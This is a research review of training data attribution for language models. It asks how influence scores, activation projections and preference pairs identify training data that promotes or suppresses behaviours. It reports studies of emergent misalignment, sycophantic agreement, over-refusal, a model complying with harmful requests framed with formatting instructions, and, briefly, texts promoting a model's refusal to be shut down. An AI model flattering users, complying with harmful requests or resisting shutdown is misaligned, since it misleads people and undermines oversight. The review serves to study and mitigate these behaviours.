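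A simple version of this value is the product of the training and validation gradients, as in TracIn. A second version also accounts for overlap between the texts in a batch, so near copies share the credit. The paper's formulas measure the change in loss, so a helpful text has a negative value, but its results use the opposite sign. In the results, a text with negative value made the model worse at predicting the validation data.

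The model was GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. It was trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, with copyrighted material removed. Training took 20,000 steps of 16 texts each, for a total of about 320,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. About 16% of these texts, or roughly 51,000, had negative value under the second version of the value.

Wang and colleagues then removed these texts and trained a new model on the rest. It reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps than the original. Neither run relied on repeated passes through the data, so removing 16% of the texts at random should have made little difference. This is good evidence that the removed texts slowed learning as a group, though it doesn't show that each of them did. Filtering by ordinary influence scores, computed only for the model's last layers, also sped up training, but slightly less.

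Some of the removed texts were useless. The lowest-scoring examples included meaningless numbers, and many texts from a collection of biomedical papers contained only blank spaces. Other removed texts looked normal. The team thinks these probably differed too much from the validation data. If so, their negative values reflect the choice of validation data more than the quality of the texts, and a model meant for another purpose might need them.

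#### Why the share isn't a general figure

The 16% figure depends on how the researchers defined the value. The values add up to the total fall in validation loss during training, so their average is positive, and it makes sense that only a minority are negative. Standard influence scores average zero at a minimum of the training loss, so a much larger share can be negative, as in the earlier example with three possible answers, where seven in ten were.

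The share can also change during training. In another test, Wang and colleagues used a mathematical text as the target and tracked the value of each part of the Pile over the first 10,000 steps. General web pages had positive value for the first few steps, when the model was learning basic English, but their value soon became negative and then approached zero. A count taken only at the start of training would therefore miss some texts that later interfere with a specialized skill.

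For a misbehavior, the share could be higher or lower than 16%. A count alone would have limited use because it doesn't distinguish strongly negative scores from weak ones that reflect only dilution. A developer looking for suppressive data also needs the sizes of the scores and some examples.

### Reporting practice in recent papers

The table below covers only a sample of seven papers, so it can't show how often studies in the field report negative influence. Four of the papers appear above, and the other three illustrate different ways of testing an attribution method.

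*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) estimates influence from small adjustments to a model's activations, its internal signals, that imitate training on random subsets of the data. The paper tests its scores by adding them up for each subset and comparing the totals with the results of actual training. This also tests the negative scores, because a wrong sign makes the total less accurate. However, the method assumes that only a few texts matter for each prediction and pushes weak scores to zero, which could remove the many small negative scores that come from dilution.

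Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compare 12 methods with one another instead of with the results of retraining. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) measures how much the top-ranked texts affect the likelihood of a sentence the model generated.

| Work | Target | Negative scores | Examples discussed | Retraining |
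|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | declining unanswerable questions | shown | some with negative scores | yes |
| Lee and colleagues | loss on single inputs and tokens | shown | some with negative scores | yes, in small models |
| Jiao and colleagues | unsafe answers, facts, test performance | not used | top-ranked | yes |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | grammar and facts | only in averages | top-ranked | yes |
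| Dagli and colleagues | loss on a test text | count toward accuracy | promoting texts | yes |
| Schoenegger and Roth | loss on a test text | kept in the rankings | cases that explain agreement between methods | no |
| *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* | likelihood of a generated sentence | not in the main test | top-ranked | removal test on four outputs |

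The table covers the main evaluations, and a paper's appendix can contain more, such as Ruis and colleagues' analysis of the lowest-ranked documents. Most of the papers include some retraining, so the compute it requires doesn't explain why so few describe the texts with the most negative scores. The retraining experiments mostly removed top-ranked texts, used random subsets, or left out all the texts on a subject. None of these approaches isolates the texts with the most negative scores.

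Retraining can reveal suppression even when nobody is looking for it. For example, when Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences about Warsaw from the training data and retrained, a model that had failed to name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic got it right. They attribute this to Warsaw no longer competing as an answer. A search for texts that support "Prague" would probably not rank sentences about Warsaw near the top.

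### Why the negative end gets less attention

The neglect of negative influence seems to come mostly from the questions researchers ask. They often want to know where a fact came from, or why a model gave a particular answer, and the natural place to look is the texts that made that output more likely. The definition of influence treats positive and negative influence alike, and scoring all the candidates identifies both, so finding the negative examples takes no extra computation.

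Texts that promote an answer are also easier to check than texts that suppress it. If a model names a capital city, a reader can see whether a top-ranked text mentions that city. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) makes this check stricter by using invented facts, which the model could have learned only from the documents that state them. Readers can't check for suppression this way. A page in another notation, or about another country's capital, can look irrelevant or even helpful, and only retraining can show that it suppressed the answer.

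Some methods also discard the information needed to identify negative influence. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* scores each document by adding up only its highest token scores. This is a sensible way to find a fact in a long document, because it keeps irrelevant passages from outweighing the one that states the fact, but it can make a suppressive document look like a promoting one. For example, if a document's tokens have scores of +3, +1, −4 and −5, the two highest add up to +4, while all four add up to −5.

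Similarity scores don't show whether a text has negative influence. Several of Schoenegger and Roth's 12 methods compare the words of two texts or numerical summaries of their meaning. These methods give low scores to unrelated texts, but would give a high score to a suppressive text about the same subject. Schoenegger and Roth found low agreement between methods that use different kinds of information. Relevant texts with negative influence may partly explain this, since a gradient method would rank them at the bottom and a similarity method near the top. Even among gradient methods, "least influential" can mean a score close to zero or a strongly negative one, depending on whether researchers rank texts by the absolute value of the score or by the score itself.

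Studies that ignore negative scores leave out information developers could use. A developer who wants to preserve a useful ability might remove the texts with the most negative scores, and the GPT-2 experiment suggests that this can save a substantial amount of training. If the aim is to reduce a misbehavior, those texts are candidates to keep or add. Grosse and colleagues searched at least 10 million texts for those that promote responses such as the refusal to be shut down. The same calculation also scores the texts predicted to make that refusal less likely, but their analysis left those texts out.

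## Does reweighting examples with negative influence scores change behavior as predicted?

Reweighting mostly didn't change behavior as predicted in the most direct test on language models so far. Deleting or double-counting the examples with the most negative scores had weak effects, some in the opposite direction from the prediction. Replacing the answers in the same examples changed behavior much more. The scores seem useful for finding examples that affect a behavior, but not reliable for predicting whether each example makes it more or less likely.

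### A direct test on abstention

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned four open models: OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B (1B means about 1 billion parameters). Their target behavior f was the average log-probability per token of short abstaining answers to 300 questions, most of which had no known answer or rested on a false premise. They scored all 64,000 fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC and selected the 1,600 highest-scoring and the 1,600 lowest-scoring examples, each 2.5% of the data.

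Abstention is a wanted behavior, so the "supposedly harmful" examples are the ones with negative scores. If abstention were unwanted, a developer would want to give these same examples more weight, so the experiment is a fair test of using negative scores to choose training data that suppresses a behavior.

Double-counting the lowest-scoring examples should reduce abstention, and deleting them should increase it. The same changes to the highest-scoring examples should have the opposite effects. For each change, the team retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order. They also applied the changes to random sets of the same size. Another language model judged whether the retrained models abstained on questions from the AbstentionBench benchmark.

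Deleting the examples or doubling their weight did not reliably work better than doing the same to random examples. The effects varied during training and between models, and some went in the wrong direction. In some runs, for instance, abstention rose after the team doubled the weight of examples that should have suppressed it. Using sets of 800 or 3,200 examples, or other weights, gave no clearer pattern. Luo and colleagues cite *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* (2026), which found similar results except for refusal.

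### Rewriting the answers

The team also tried response rewriting on the same sets, keeping each prompt and replacing its answer with one of 80 generic abstaining sentences. The table shows how often the models then abstained on unanswerable questions.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
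| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting either the highest- or lowest-scoring examples worked better than rewriting random ones in all four models, and rewriting the lowest-scoring examples worked best in three of them. Rewriting examples with answers that complied with the prompt instead of abstaining moved behavior in the opposite direction. Rewriting more examples had a larger effect, unlike reweighting more examples. However, the share of OLMo2-7B's abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77% to 68% after the lowest-scoring examples were rewritten.

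The comparison with random sets shows that the ranking picks out prompts where a new answer has an unusually large effect. These gains don't show that the original answers suppressed abstention, because rewriting an example both removes the original answer and adds one that directly trains the model to abstain.

The sign of the influence score seems to matter little when choosing which training examples to target with abstaining answers. Judging by the model's internal activations, examples from both ends of the ranking were more closely related to unanswerable questions than the average training example. In a comparison of selection methods on OLMo2-1B, the two best were choosing examples by the absolute value of the score and choosing them by the signed score. This fits the idea that relevance determines the size of a score but not its sign.

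An example's influence score can also have opposite signs in different models. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 49.5% of their lowest-scoring examples, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. But Gemma3-4B's lowest-scoring set overlapped with the highest-scoring sets of the other three models by 12.5% to 15.2%, so some examples predicted to suppress abstention in Gemma are predicted to promote it in the others. Gemma was also the only model in which rewriting the highest-scoring examples worked better.

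### The same test on safety refusal

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B, with refusal of harmful requests as the target. The table gives scores on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, which are meant to trick models into answering dangerous requests, and on XSTest, which is meant to detect over-refusal. Higher scores are better on both.

| Change to the data | Examples changed | Predicted effect on refusal | WildJailbreak (harmful) | XSTest |
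|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.792 | 0.516 |
| Double weight | lowest-scoring | fall | 0.784 | 0.544 |
| Double weight | highest-scoring | rise | 0.779 | 0.536 |
| Double weight | random | – | 0.793 | 0.524 |
| Deletion | lowest-scoring | rise | 0.784 | 0.516 |
| Deletion | highest-scoring | fall | 0.784 | 0.472 |
| Deletion | random | – | 0.763 | 0.600 |
| Rewriting as refusals | lowest-scoring | – | 0.831 | 0.368 |
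| Rewriting as refusals | highest-scoring | – | 0.880 | 0.252 |
| Rewriting as refusals | random | – | 0.795 | 0.504 |

All four reweighting tests slightly lowered the WildJailbreak score, but only two were predicted to, which is no better than guessing. Double-counting the examples with negative influence scores and deleting them both gave a score of 0.784. Deleting random examples changed the score by 0.029, more than any of the four tests did, so I read the reweighting effects as noise.

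Rewriting the highest-scoring examples as refusals raised the WildJailbreak score from 0.792 to 0.880 but lowered the XSTest score from 0.516 to 0.252. Luo and colleagues interpret the fall as over-refusal, which is plausible. But rewriting the same examples to comply also lowered the XSTest score to 0.252, and it lowered the WildJailbreak score to 0.334. The XSTest score therefore can't be a simple measure of how many harmless requests the model answers.

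### Do the scores find relevant examples?

Reweighting high-scoring examples can only work if those examples are related to the target. Sindlinger and colleagues tested for relevance by training one model on a full training set and another on the same set without any of the sentences that had a certain property. Comparing the two models confirmed that the first had learned the property from those sentences. They then checked whether attribution methods ranked those sentences near the top for the first model.

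On average, the methods favored these sentences, but many of the top ten for a given query lacked the property. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. Many of the others were indirectly relevant. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten named only one of the two parts. The study looked at the top of the ranking and didn't reweight any examples, so it supports the relevance of high-scoring examples but doesn't test whether low scores have the correct sign.

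Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in an earlier study, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, then checked whether the example ranked most influential for a harmful answer was one of the 20. With 20 harmless examples, gradient-based methods got this right 83% to 95% of the time. With 230 harmless examples, they were right 10% to 21% of the time for Mistral and at most 7% for Llama, compared with 8% for picking at random. For one question about insider trading, the top-ranked example was about recycling paper. A method that compared the model's activations instead was right at least 96% of the time.

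This result counts against negative influence less than it seems to, because Li and colleagues treat a larger absolute score as more influence, whether the score is positive or negative. A harmless example that strongly suppressed the harmful answer could therefore rank first and count as an error. They also used rougher curvature estimates than EK-FAC. Still, a developer who used these rankings to clean a dataset would have missed most of the harmful examples.

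Different gradient methods can also give different directions for an example's influence. Schoenegger and Roth compared ordinary gradient similarity with a version that corrects for curvature, on 1,000 documents for each of 35 fine-tuned models. The average correlation between the two rankings was negligible. Yet a simple classifier using one method's scores predicted with high accuracy which of two documents the other method would rank higher.

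The classifier's design may explain this result. The team fitted it separately for each test example, with a single input and no constant term, so it could only keep the first method's order or reverse it. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero would then mean that the two methods often agree for some test examples and give roughly opposite orders for others. Schoenegger and Roth don't draw this conclusion, and their study can't show which method is right. If the conclusion is correct, whether a document counts as suppressive can depend on how researchers treat curvature.

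### Why the predictions fail

#### Small changes and large ones

An influence score measures the rate at which behavior changes when an example's weight changes slightly, so its predictions can be inaccurate for large changes, such as deleting or double-counting 1,600 examples. In the earlier set of ten texts, five give answer A, three give B and two give C, so a fully trained model gives B a probability of 0.3. The influence scores predict that deleting one A text raises B's log-probability by 0.1, so deleting all five should raise it by 0.5. It actually rises by 0.69, because B's share becomes 3 in 5. Counting the five A texts twice should lower B's log-probability by 0.5, but it falls by only 0.41, because B's share becomes 3 in 15.

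In both cases, the predicted effect has the right direction but the wrong size. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found much the same in logistic regression, a simple model with a single best setting of its parameters. For each of five datasets, they retrained the model after removing each of 1,700 groups, which ranged from 0.25% to 25% of the training data. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 to 0.99, and the predictions were usually too small. One exception was groups that suppress the right answer, whose removal should lower the loss on a test example. Their actual effect wasn't consistently larger than predicted.

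So a large change doesn't by itself explain why effects on language models go in the opposite direction from the one predicted. But the comparison with logistic regression has limits. Koh and colleagues prove that predicted and actual effects need not agree in general, and the predictions are less reliable for neural networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* found that, in a small image classifier, the error from treating the effect as proportional to the change in weight rose sharply as more examples were removed.

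If set size were the main problem, predictions should be more accurate for smaller sets. Luo and colleagues did not see this with 800 examples, but smaller sets also have smaller effects, which are harder to tell from noise.

#### Groups and redundancy

Adding up individual scores can also select the wrong group. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) describes cancellation, where removing either of two examples raises the quantity of interest, but removing both raises it less than removing just one. A list of the most negative scores would include both. The paper's remedy is to remove the top example, refit the model, rescore the rest and repeat. This works in linear regression, where the proof covers groups of two, but refitting a language model 1,600 times would take far too much compute.

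Redundancy in the training data is a more likely reason for the weak effects of deletion. After Luo and colleagues deleted 1,600 examples, 62,400 remained, many of which presumably teach the same habit of answering questions. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences supporting thousands of facts, accuracy on those facts fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points.

Redundancy explains less about double-counting, which leaves every example in place. Double-counting may have little effect because the model already gives the original answers a fairly high probability. Ren and Sutherland's gap G would then be small, and extra weight would change the model little. The model would give an abstaining answer to the same prompt a low probability, so training on that answer would produce a much larger gradient. That would explain why rewriting has a strong effect on examples that hardly respond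 to reweighting.

#### Effects that fade

A model can also learn something from an example and then lose it. Speck and Shepard (2026) measured this in *Learned, Then Lost* by training 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch. Runs with the same random seed were bitwise identical until step 200 of 9,536, when the team replaced one of the 256 texts in the batch. The new text contained a 194-token passage that differed between conditions.

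Fifty steps later, models that had seen one of the two readable passages predicted it better than models that had seen the other, by about 0.04 in average log-probability per token. This held for all eight seeds. By the end of training, the team could no longer detect a difference for either passage, though the test could have missed differences smaller than about 0.03 for one passage and 0.08 for the other.

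One passage early in pretraining is a much weaker intervention than 1,600 examples in fine-tuning. But Luo and colleagues also trained on each example only once, and even in their experiments, rewriting the highest-scoring examples often caused a large early shift that then shrank. The effect of rewriting the lowest-scoring examples tended to grow. The ordinary influence score doesn't account for when the model saw an example, so it can't show whether an effect will last or be erased by later training.

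#### Errors in the curvature

Li and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the curvature estimate. If the Hessian has few directions with substantial curvature, adding the usual small constant to its diagonal makes its inverse almost the same in every direction. Multiplying by the inverse then does little more than rescale the gradients, so the score is close to a scaled dot product of gradients. In their tests, methods with and without the Hessian often performed about equally.

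The curvature correction seems to help when the estimates are better. K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, found more relevant sentences than plain gradient similarity for all four grammatical patterns that Sindlinger and colleagues studied. EK-FAC was clearly better than gradient products at choosing examples to rewrite in the comparison on OLMo2-1B. But the failed reweighting predictions also used EK-FAC, so a poor curvature estimate can't be the whole explanation, though an even better estimate might improve the signs.

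Li and colleagues also argue that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which needn't match changes in behavior. Fine-tuning Llama2-7B on harmful examples moved its parameters about as far as fine-tuning on harmless ones, but only the harmful examples made it answer dangerous requests. Speck and Shepard's results support this argument. Replacing one training text moved the final parameters up to 44% as far as changing the random seed did, but had no detectable effect on the loss on new text.

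I find this argument weaker as an objection to the score itself, because the influence score multiplies the predicted parameter shift by ∇f and so depends on the shift's direction as well as its length. A more serious mismatch is between f and the behavior researchers measure. Luo and colleagues computed influence on the log-probability of a few hundred short refusals or abstentions, then counted how often the model declined in its own words. Reweighting could change those log-probabilities without changing how often the model declines.

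#### Noise between runs

Keeping the data in the same order, as Luo and colleagues did, removes only one source of chance. Speck and Shepard's runs had the same starting parameters and data order, but changing a single text still made the parameters end up far apart. Any change to the data therefore causes some arbitrary variation in addition to its intended effect, and the random sets in Luo and colleagues' experiment help show how much.

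Influence scores are also noisy. *f-INE* (2025) trained models repeatedly with different seeds and data orders, and found that influence functions and two other attribution methods selected inconsistent sets of examples from run to run. An example may therefore rank near the bottom partly by chance. This problem should be smaller for the extreme scores in a large dataset, but selecting extreme scores also favors examples with large errors.

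Averaging over many retraining runs makes the effects of reweighting easier to detect. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, compared influence scores computed from compressed gradients with the results of retraining, using GPT-2 and a small set of Wikipedia articles. Their method, which builds on EK-FAC, predicted the results better than other ways of compressing the gradients. This suggests that the scores help predict the effects of retraining, at least for a small model and for the loss on similar text. That loss is much easier to predict than whether a model declines a request. If the effect of reweighting is so small that it takes dozens of runs to detect, the scores have little value for steering a behavior.

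### A different question from retraining

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* defends the scores as accurate answers to a different question, about a small adjustment to the finished model. The paper calls the result of this adjustment the proximal Bregman response function. With the sign convention used here, the adjusted parameters θ minimize

(1/N) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

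where θₛ is the finished model's parameters. The first term penalizes changes in the model's outputs on the N training examples. For a language model, Dᵢ measures how far the new probabilities move from the finished model's own probabilities, not from the correct answers. The second term gives example z a little extra weight, and the third penalizes changes in the parameters.

When ε is zero, the finished model is already the best solution, even if the developers stopped training early, so there is no need to assume that training reached a minimum. As ε increases from zero, the rate at which f changes is the usual influence score, with the Gauss-Newton Hessian and a small constant λ added to its diagonal. *Steering by Influence* (2026) stresses that the score is exact for this question. Using EK-FAC does add an approximation. Grosse and colleagues use the same interpretation for large language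 models.

The 2022 paper tested the idea by deleting one random training example at a time, 20 for each network, and comparing the predicted changes in test loss with three kinds of actual change. The table shows the correlations for networks trained on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Further training from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
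| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions per network, the correlations in the first two columns are imprecise, but they are clearly far below those in the last. The paper attributes the mismatch with retraining mainly to three differences between retraining and what influence scores estimate. Retraining starts from the initial parameters instead of the trained ones, nothing holds the parameters near their old values, and further training keeps improving the model on the rest of the data. Errors in the influence calculation itself were at least ten times smaller for most networks. For a small language model, the largest difference came from stopping training before it converged.

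The defense explains how a score can be correct and still fail to predict what Luo and colleagues measured, since they retrained from the base model each time. It doesn't justify using scores to choose training data, because a developer who deletes or double-counts examples before a new run also needs to predict the effect of retraining. The scores are better suited to predicting the effect of a small edit to a finished model, such as a few more training steps on the lowest-scoring examples with a penalty for changing its other outputs. Luo and colleagues didn't test this, and even then the prediction would be about f rather than the broader behavior.

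A negative score is a good reason to inspect an example, but it doesn't show that adding more of it will suppress a behavior. In fine-tuning, developers can change the answers, and examples at both ends of the ranking are useful ones to change. A small model's ranking may be enough, since examples chosen with OLMo2-1B's scores were generally still much better targets for rewriting than random ones in the three larger models. Pretraining documents have no separate answer to replace, so a developer would have to retrain several times with and without a group of low-scoring texts and compare the results with those for random groups.

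## Can model activations and preference pairs reveal what data will suppress?

Researchers can often predict whether data will suppress a trait by comparing a model's internal activations on two answers to the same prompt. Preference-tuning data already comes in such pairs, and a pair should suppress a trait when the rejected answer shows more of it than the preferred one. Scoring each text alone takes less compute, but a low score may mean only that the text is unrelated to the trait.

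### Scoring a text along a direction

As a model reads a token, its activations at each layer form a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers treat this list as a point in space and look for a direction in which the points move as a text shows more of a trait. The simplest way to find one is to collect answers that show the trait and neutral answers to the same prompts, average the activations in each group, and subtract the neutral average from the other. Rosser and Lee, in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, instead had a model write answers at both extremes of a trait and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets apart by their activations. The classifier's weights give the direction.

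To check a direction, researchers add it to the activations while the model generates text and see whether the trait becomes stronger. Some directions last through most of training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took trait directions from early checkpoints of OLMo 3 and found that they still steered the finished model.

The projection of a training example measures how far its activations lie along the direction:

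P = v · a(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the training answer, a is the average activation over the answer, and v is the direction. The calculation needs only one forward pass over the text and no gradients.

A high projection suggests that the example shows the trait, but a low one could mean either that the example opposes the trait or that it is unrelated to it. If the direction represents cruelty, an answer that talks someone out of revenge and a bread recipe could both have low values. A negative value doesn't distinguish these cases, because the zero point is partly arbitrary. Rosser and Lee first subtract the average activations of the training documents, so a negative value in their method means only that a document shows less of the trait than the average document.

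An answer that opposes a trait may not lie in the opposite direction from that trait in activation space. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 versions of Qwen3-8B, each fine-tuned on a different trait, by how fine-tuning shifted their activations on neutral prompts. All the shifts had a large part in common. After the researchers removed it, the shifts for traits that should be opposites, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, pointed in opposite directions no more than those for random pairs of traits. This evidence is indirect because the directions describe fine-tuned models rather than single texts, but it is a reason not to assume that the examples at the bottom of a projection ranking will suppress the trait.

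### Comparing with the model's own answer

The projection difference removes much of the ambiguity by asking how the training answer differs from what the model would have written anyway:

D = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where y′ is the model's own answer to the same prompt before training. If D is negative, the training answer shows less of the trait than the model's own answer, so learning it should push the model away from the trait. The table gives invented values for flattery.

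| Training answer | Its projection | Projection of the model's own answer | Projection difference | Predicted effect on flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild praise, where the model would gush | 2 | 5 | −3 | suppresses |
| Mild praise, where the model would be neutral | 2 | 0 | +2 | promotes |
| Gushing praise, where the model would gush | 5 | 5 | 0 | little or none |
| A plain recipe, where the model would give one | 0 | 0 | 0 | little or none |

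The mild praise has the same projection in both rows but opposite predicted effects. Ranking by projection alone would also put the gushing answer at the top, although the model has little left to learn from it.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) derive the projection difference from the influence score in *Concept Influence*. They let f be the model's activation along v on a test prompt, then drop the inverse Hessian. From the remaining formula, they also drop a matrix that describes how a change in activations on the training prompt carries over to the test prompt. This leaves v multiplied by the direction in which the activations would have to move to fit the training answer. They approximate that movement by the difference between the activations for the training answer and those for the model's own answer.

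The carry-over matrix plays much the same role as K in Ren and Sutherland's formula. Without it, the projection difference predicts a push away from the trait on the training prompt, but not whether that push will extend to other prompts.

These shortcuts are much faster than influence functions. For 1,000 examples, Kowal and colleagues needed 57 seconds for projections, 142 seconds for projection differences, which require the model to write its own answers, and 1,161 seconds for influence functions. At those rates, a million examples would take about 16 hours with projections and 13 days with influence functions, not counting the time needed to estimate the Hessian. The shortcuts also run on the model before fine-tuning, so a developer can use them to choose the data.

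### Removing the lowest-scoring examples

Researchers can test whether low-scoring examples suppress a misbehavior by removing them and retraining. Kowal and colleagues did this with four datasets that cause emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model misbehave broadly. The datasets covered extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty arithmetic, and half of each was harmless. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these mixtures, and another model rated the results for "evil" from 0 to 100.

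Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the rating. Removing the lowest-scoring ones raised it, and models trained on only the top 10% to 20% of a dataset could be much more "evil" than models trained on all of it. For insecure code, the rating rose from about 1 to about 10. The full dataset also included the top examples, so the rest of the data must have been reducing their effect.

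As a group, then, the low-scoring examples suppressed the misbehavior. But they were probably mostly harmless answers, and mixing benign data into a harmful fine-tuning set can reduce misbehavior by dilution. The result would look the same whether the examples opposed the misbehavior or only diluted it.

Projections did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice, but sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples among the arithmetic problems, where projection differences did better. Projection differences were also the best method for tracing sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, in the opinion and medical datasets. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this is because the model was already somewhat sycophantic, so it mattered how much more sycophantic an answer was than the model's own. Their most accurate method overall keeps the gradients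 and the Hessian and takes about as long as influence functions.

#### When every example is harmful

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. They then ranked the examples with gradient-based scores. Because every example was bad advice, the low end of the ranking couldn't consist of harmless answers. They removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model 12 times for each condition.

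| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Highest-scoring 20% | about 40% |
| Lowest-scoring 20% | almost 55% |

Removing the lowest-scoring examples had about twice the effect of removing the highest-scoring ones. The results barely changed when the team repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training constant, so some of the bad advice was suppressing misalignment.

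Yet the low-scoring examples weren't safe to train on. A model trained on 5% of the bad advice gave misaligned answers up to 60% of the time with one selection and about 20% with another, compared with less than 5% for the original model. The same example can therefore raise misalignment relative to the original model but lower it relative to a model trained further on worse examples.

Influence scores did much better here than in the study by Luo and colleagues, where deleting low-scoring examples had little effect. Several differences could explain this. Paulo and colleagues removed 20% of the data instead of 2.5%, and averaged over 12 runs. They also contrasted aligned with misaligned answers to the same questions, much as Sindlinger and colleagues contrasted right and wrong sentences. Even so, the rankings were specific to each model. For career advice, the scores from some pairs of models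 were negatively correlated.

#### The "safest" 5% of a real dataset

Kowal and colleagues also ranked the conversations in OpenAssistant, which were written by volunteers and of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% with the lowest projections gave the same test score and an "evil" rating of 0.8.

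This is a good result for filtering, but it isn't evidence of suppression, because the rating of 0.8 is still slightly above the model's rating before fine-tuning. We would expect this if the "safest" examples were mostly unrelated to evil. Some of the benefit may also come from training on less data, since the rating tended to rise with the amount of data.

### The sign of a preference pair

Preference tuning gives every example a built-in comparison. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that most of the suppression of traits in OLMo 3 happens at this stage. The usual algorithm, DPO, starts by measuring how far training has already widened the gap between the preferred answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻:

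m = [log p(y⁺) − log p₀(y⁺)] − [log p(y⁻) − log p₀(y⁻)]

Here p₀ is the probability under the model at the start of preference tuning and p is the current probability. The loss on the pair is −log σ(βm), where β is a constant and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A training step that reduces this loss changes a target behavior f by about

Δf = η · β · [1 − σ(βm)] · ∇f · [∇log p(y⁺) − ∇log p(y⁻)]

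where η is the step size. The last bracket determines the sign. If both answers are polite, the gradients for politeness largely cancel, and the pair teaches little about it. If the rejected answer flatters the user more than the preferred one does, the step reduces flattery, even when the preferred answer contains some flattery too. Supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred answer could increase flattery, if the model would otherwise have been neutral.

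The factor 1 − σ(βm) shrinks as the model learns the pair. At the start, m is zero and the factor is one half, whichever answer is labeled "preferred". Switching the labels therefore exactly reverses the first step. Later steps are harder to predict, partly because of the squeezing effect, which can make both answers less likely.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects. About half of the preference data for OLMo 3 pairs a preferred answer by Qwen3-32B with a rejected answer by the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gives in to objections over 20 times as often as the smaller one. Before preference tuning, the OLMo model gave in 12% of the time. Training on these pairs raised the rate to 35%, and training on the same pairs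 with the labels switched lowered it to 0.6%.

A person reading the data would probably not have predicted either result. Only 11 conversations in the full preference dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and the assistant never wrongly gave in. The difference between the two writers was enough to change the model's behavior. When Blank and colleagues instead used the preferred answers for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the rate rose less than half as much as with DPO.

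### Deleting pairs and switching their labels

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri used activations to find the preference pairs that had accidentally taught OLMo 2 7B a harmful behavior. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Before preference tuning, the model refused certain harmful requests, but afterward it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction. When asked to spread false information about a competitor in "no more than 50 words", it never complied before tuning and complied 95% of the time afterward.

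They found 150 prompts on which the model behaved differently before and after preference tuning. For each prompt, they subtracted the activations for the earlier model's answer from those for the later model's answer, then averaged the differences to get a direction. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one, and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

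This ranking avoids the ambiguity of a plain projection. In the five highest-ranked pairs, with similarities of 0.57 to 0.59, the preferred answer complied with a questionable request and the rejected one refused. The reverse was true in the five lowest-ranked pairs (−0.57 to −0.63). Pairs unrelated to the behavior should fall in the middle.

Xiao and Aranguri changed the data in three ways, retrained, and tested the models on 120 real user prompts of the same form.

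| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Delete the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Switch the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Drop pairs with answers from four of the 20 models that wrote them | 84% |

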